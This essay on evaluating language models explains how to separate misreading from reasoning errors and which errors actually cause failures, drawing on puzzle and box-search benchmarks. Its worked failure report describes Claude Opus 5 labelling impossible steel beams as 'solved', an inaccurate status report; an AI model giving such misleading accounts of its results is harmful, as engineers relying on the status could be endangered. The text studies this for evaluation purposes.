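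A correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, so anyone who needs a model to apply the concept should test that directly. This advice holds even if people also have trouble applying concepts they can define. The rates come from models that were already in use by early 2025.

### Reading errors and tracking errors

A failed test is more useful if evaluators can tell which part of the task went wrong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three psychological tests for ten models. It distinguishes grounding failures, such as misreading the material, from cognitive failures, which are failures of the ability being tested.

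In one test, the model opens boxes to find a hidden piece. The piece then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and the search continues until every box has held it. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of piece. The model can see all its earlier moves, so it must work out which boxes are still worth opening but doesn't need to remember what it has done.

Opening a box that can't contain a piece counts as a cognitive failure. Naming a box that doesn't exist, or giving an answer the program can't read, counts as a grounding failure. The table gives average errors per run on the hard version.

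| Model and format | Score | Cognitive errors | Grounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, picture | 0.63 | 25.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5, text | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, picture | 0.79 | 24.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, text | 0.81 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, text | 0.76 | 19.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's "cognitive" errors on the pictures probably began with misreading, since a model that mistakes one box for another may well reopen an empty one. In the table, neither model made any cognitive errors on the text version, which requires just as much tracking. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. That explanation fits o4-mini and Qwen better, because their errors persisted when there was no picture to misread.

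The researchers sorted errors by type but did not test whether correcting the reading would also remove the tracking errors. Comparing the two formats roughly tests this, and it shows that the type of error alone does not reliably indicate its cause.

The comparison with people was more careful. Eleven participants averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see them, as the models could. Most of the participants' difficulty therefore came from having to remember their moves, which the models' version of the test didn't require.

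Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models notes that restated the current position. The average improvement on the hard text version wasn't statistically significant, but GLM 4.5V's score rose from 0.54 to 0.85 and GLM 4.6V's from 0.57 to 0.80. These gains are uncertain because each model had only three runs. Still, the strongest models had little room to improve, so the average could easily hide a real benefit for weaker ones.

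### Errors that cause failure and errors that accompany it

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) added errors on purpose. Their benchmark consists of grid puzzles such as Bridges, where the solver connects numbered islands with the right number of bridges, and Undead, where the solver places monsters among mirrors so that the right number are visible from each point on the edge.

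Another model labelled the errors in 750 of DeepSeek V3.2's chains of thought, 455 of which had led to wrong answers. DeepSeek explicitly gave up in 76% of those 455, but never before using 22,000 tokens, so giving up was probably a result of its difficulties rather than their cause.

The researchers then tested four other errors. They gave DeepSeek roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, either unchanged or altered to contain one kind of error, and had it finish the puzzle. They used 300 puzzles of each type for every condition.

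| Error | Share of failed answers with it | Change in accuracy on Bridges | Change in accuracy on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Committing early to a wrong path | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | −7.8 points (borderline) | −11.7 points |
| Breaking a rule of the puzzle | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |

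An evaluator who only counted errors would have tried to fix repeated reasoning, which was common but did no measurable harm, instead of rule-breaking, which was rare but harmful. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek could sometimes recover from a wrong board because the list of moves was still correct, whereas a broken rule created no inconsistency to detect.

An error's importance depends on how often it occurs as well as how much harm it does. If the labels are complete, preventing every broken rule could correct at most 4% of the failed answers. Early commitment is a better target because it was both common and harmful.

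The experiment shows that these errors can cause failure, but not that they caused the failures in the original 455 answers. It also added only two cycles of repeated reasoning, so it doesn't rule out harm when a model repeats its reasoning until its budget runs out. A more direct test would be to correct the first serious error in each of DeepSeek's own failed attempts and check whether the model then solves the puzzle.

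Attempts to fix the failures had mixed results. None of 11 prompt conditions significantly improved accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles. Writing the cells as comma-separated numbers raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges by 37 points but lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on Undead by 26 points. In METR's terms, this is a tradeoff, and an evaluator who wants to measure ability should use the better format for each puzzle.

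Maniparambil and colleagues also gave DeepSeek tools that tracked the board and listed the remaining constraints. It solved 50% of the hard Bridges puzzles with the tools and 40% without. They conclude that its main difficulty was extracting constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. The format results support this, but the difference is five puzzles out of 50, and DeepSeek still failed to solve half the puzzles when given the constraints.

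### A worked failure report

Evaluators could record each systematic failure in a form others can check. The example below uses Yang and Wang's results for Claude Opus 5, which accepted steel beams that could not carry their loads.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | A beam that would collapse at a load factor of 1.701 has to carry 2.211. The question asks for several quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". |
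| Model and date | Claude Opus 5, October 2026. Opus 4.8 made the same kind of error. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected every impossible beam. |
| Conditions | A full answer with one overall status. Access to Python made no detectable difference. |
| Frequency | Opus 5 accepted 19 of 20 impossible beams. With an explicit rule about when to decline, it accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs, which included turbine discs. |
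| Direction | It accepts impossible designs. It solved all 20 possible beams. |
| Controls | It calculated the limit accurately in all ten separate questions. Asked only whether a design was possible, it rejected all 40 new impossible designs and no possible ones. |
| Explanations tested | The evidence counts against poor calculation and against a wish to keep the other valid answers. A missing assumption in the question explains only some of the errors. |
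| Explanation still open | The model may use "solved" to mean that it has finished the calculation. |
| Prediction | Of 40 new impossible designs in the format with the explicit rule, Opus 5 will accept between 12 and 30. Asked only whether each design is possible, it will accept no more than four. |
| Ability | Opus 5 can recognise an impossible design. |
| Reliability | An engineer should not rely on the status in a full answer. |

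The predicted ranges allow for chance variation in both the old and new results. A result outside them would mean that an important condition is missing from the report.

Opus 5 may have answered "solved" only to report that its calculation was finished, and this explanation needs a separate test. An evaluator could replace "solved" and "cannot solve" with "the beam can carry this load" and "the beam cannot carry this load", and leave the rest of the question unchanged. If the explanation is right, Opus 5 should now reject nearly all the impossible beams. If it still accepts many of them, the wording was not the main problem.
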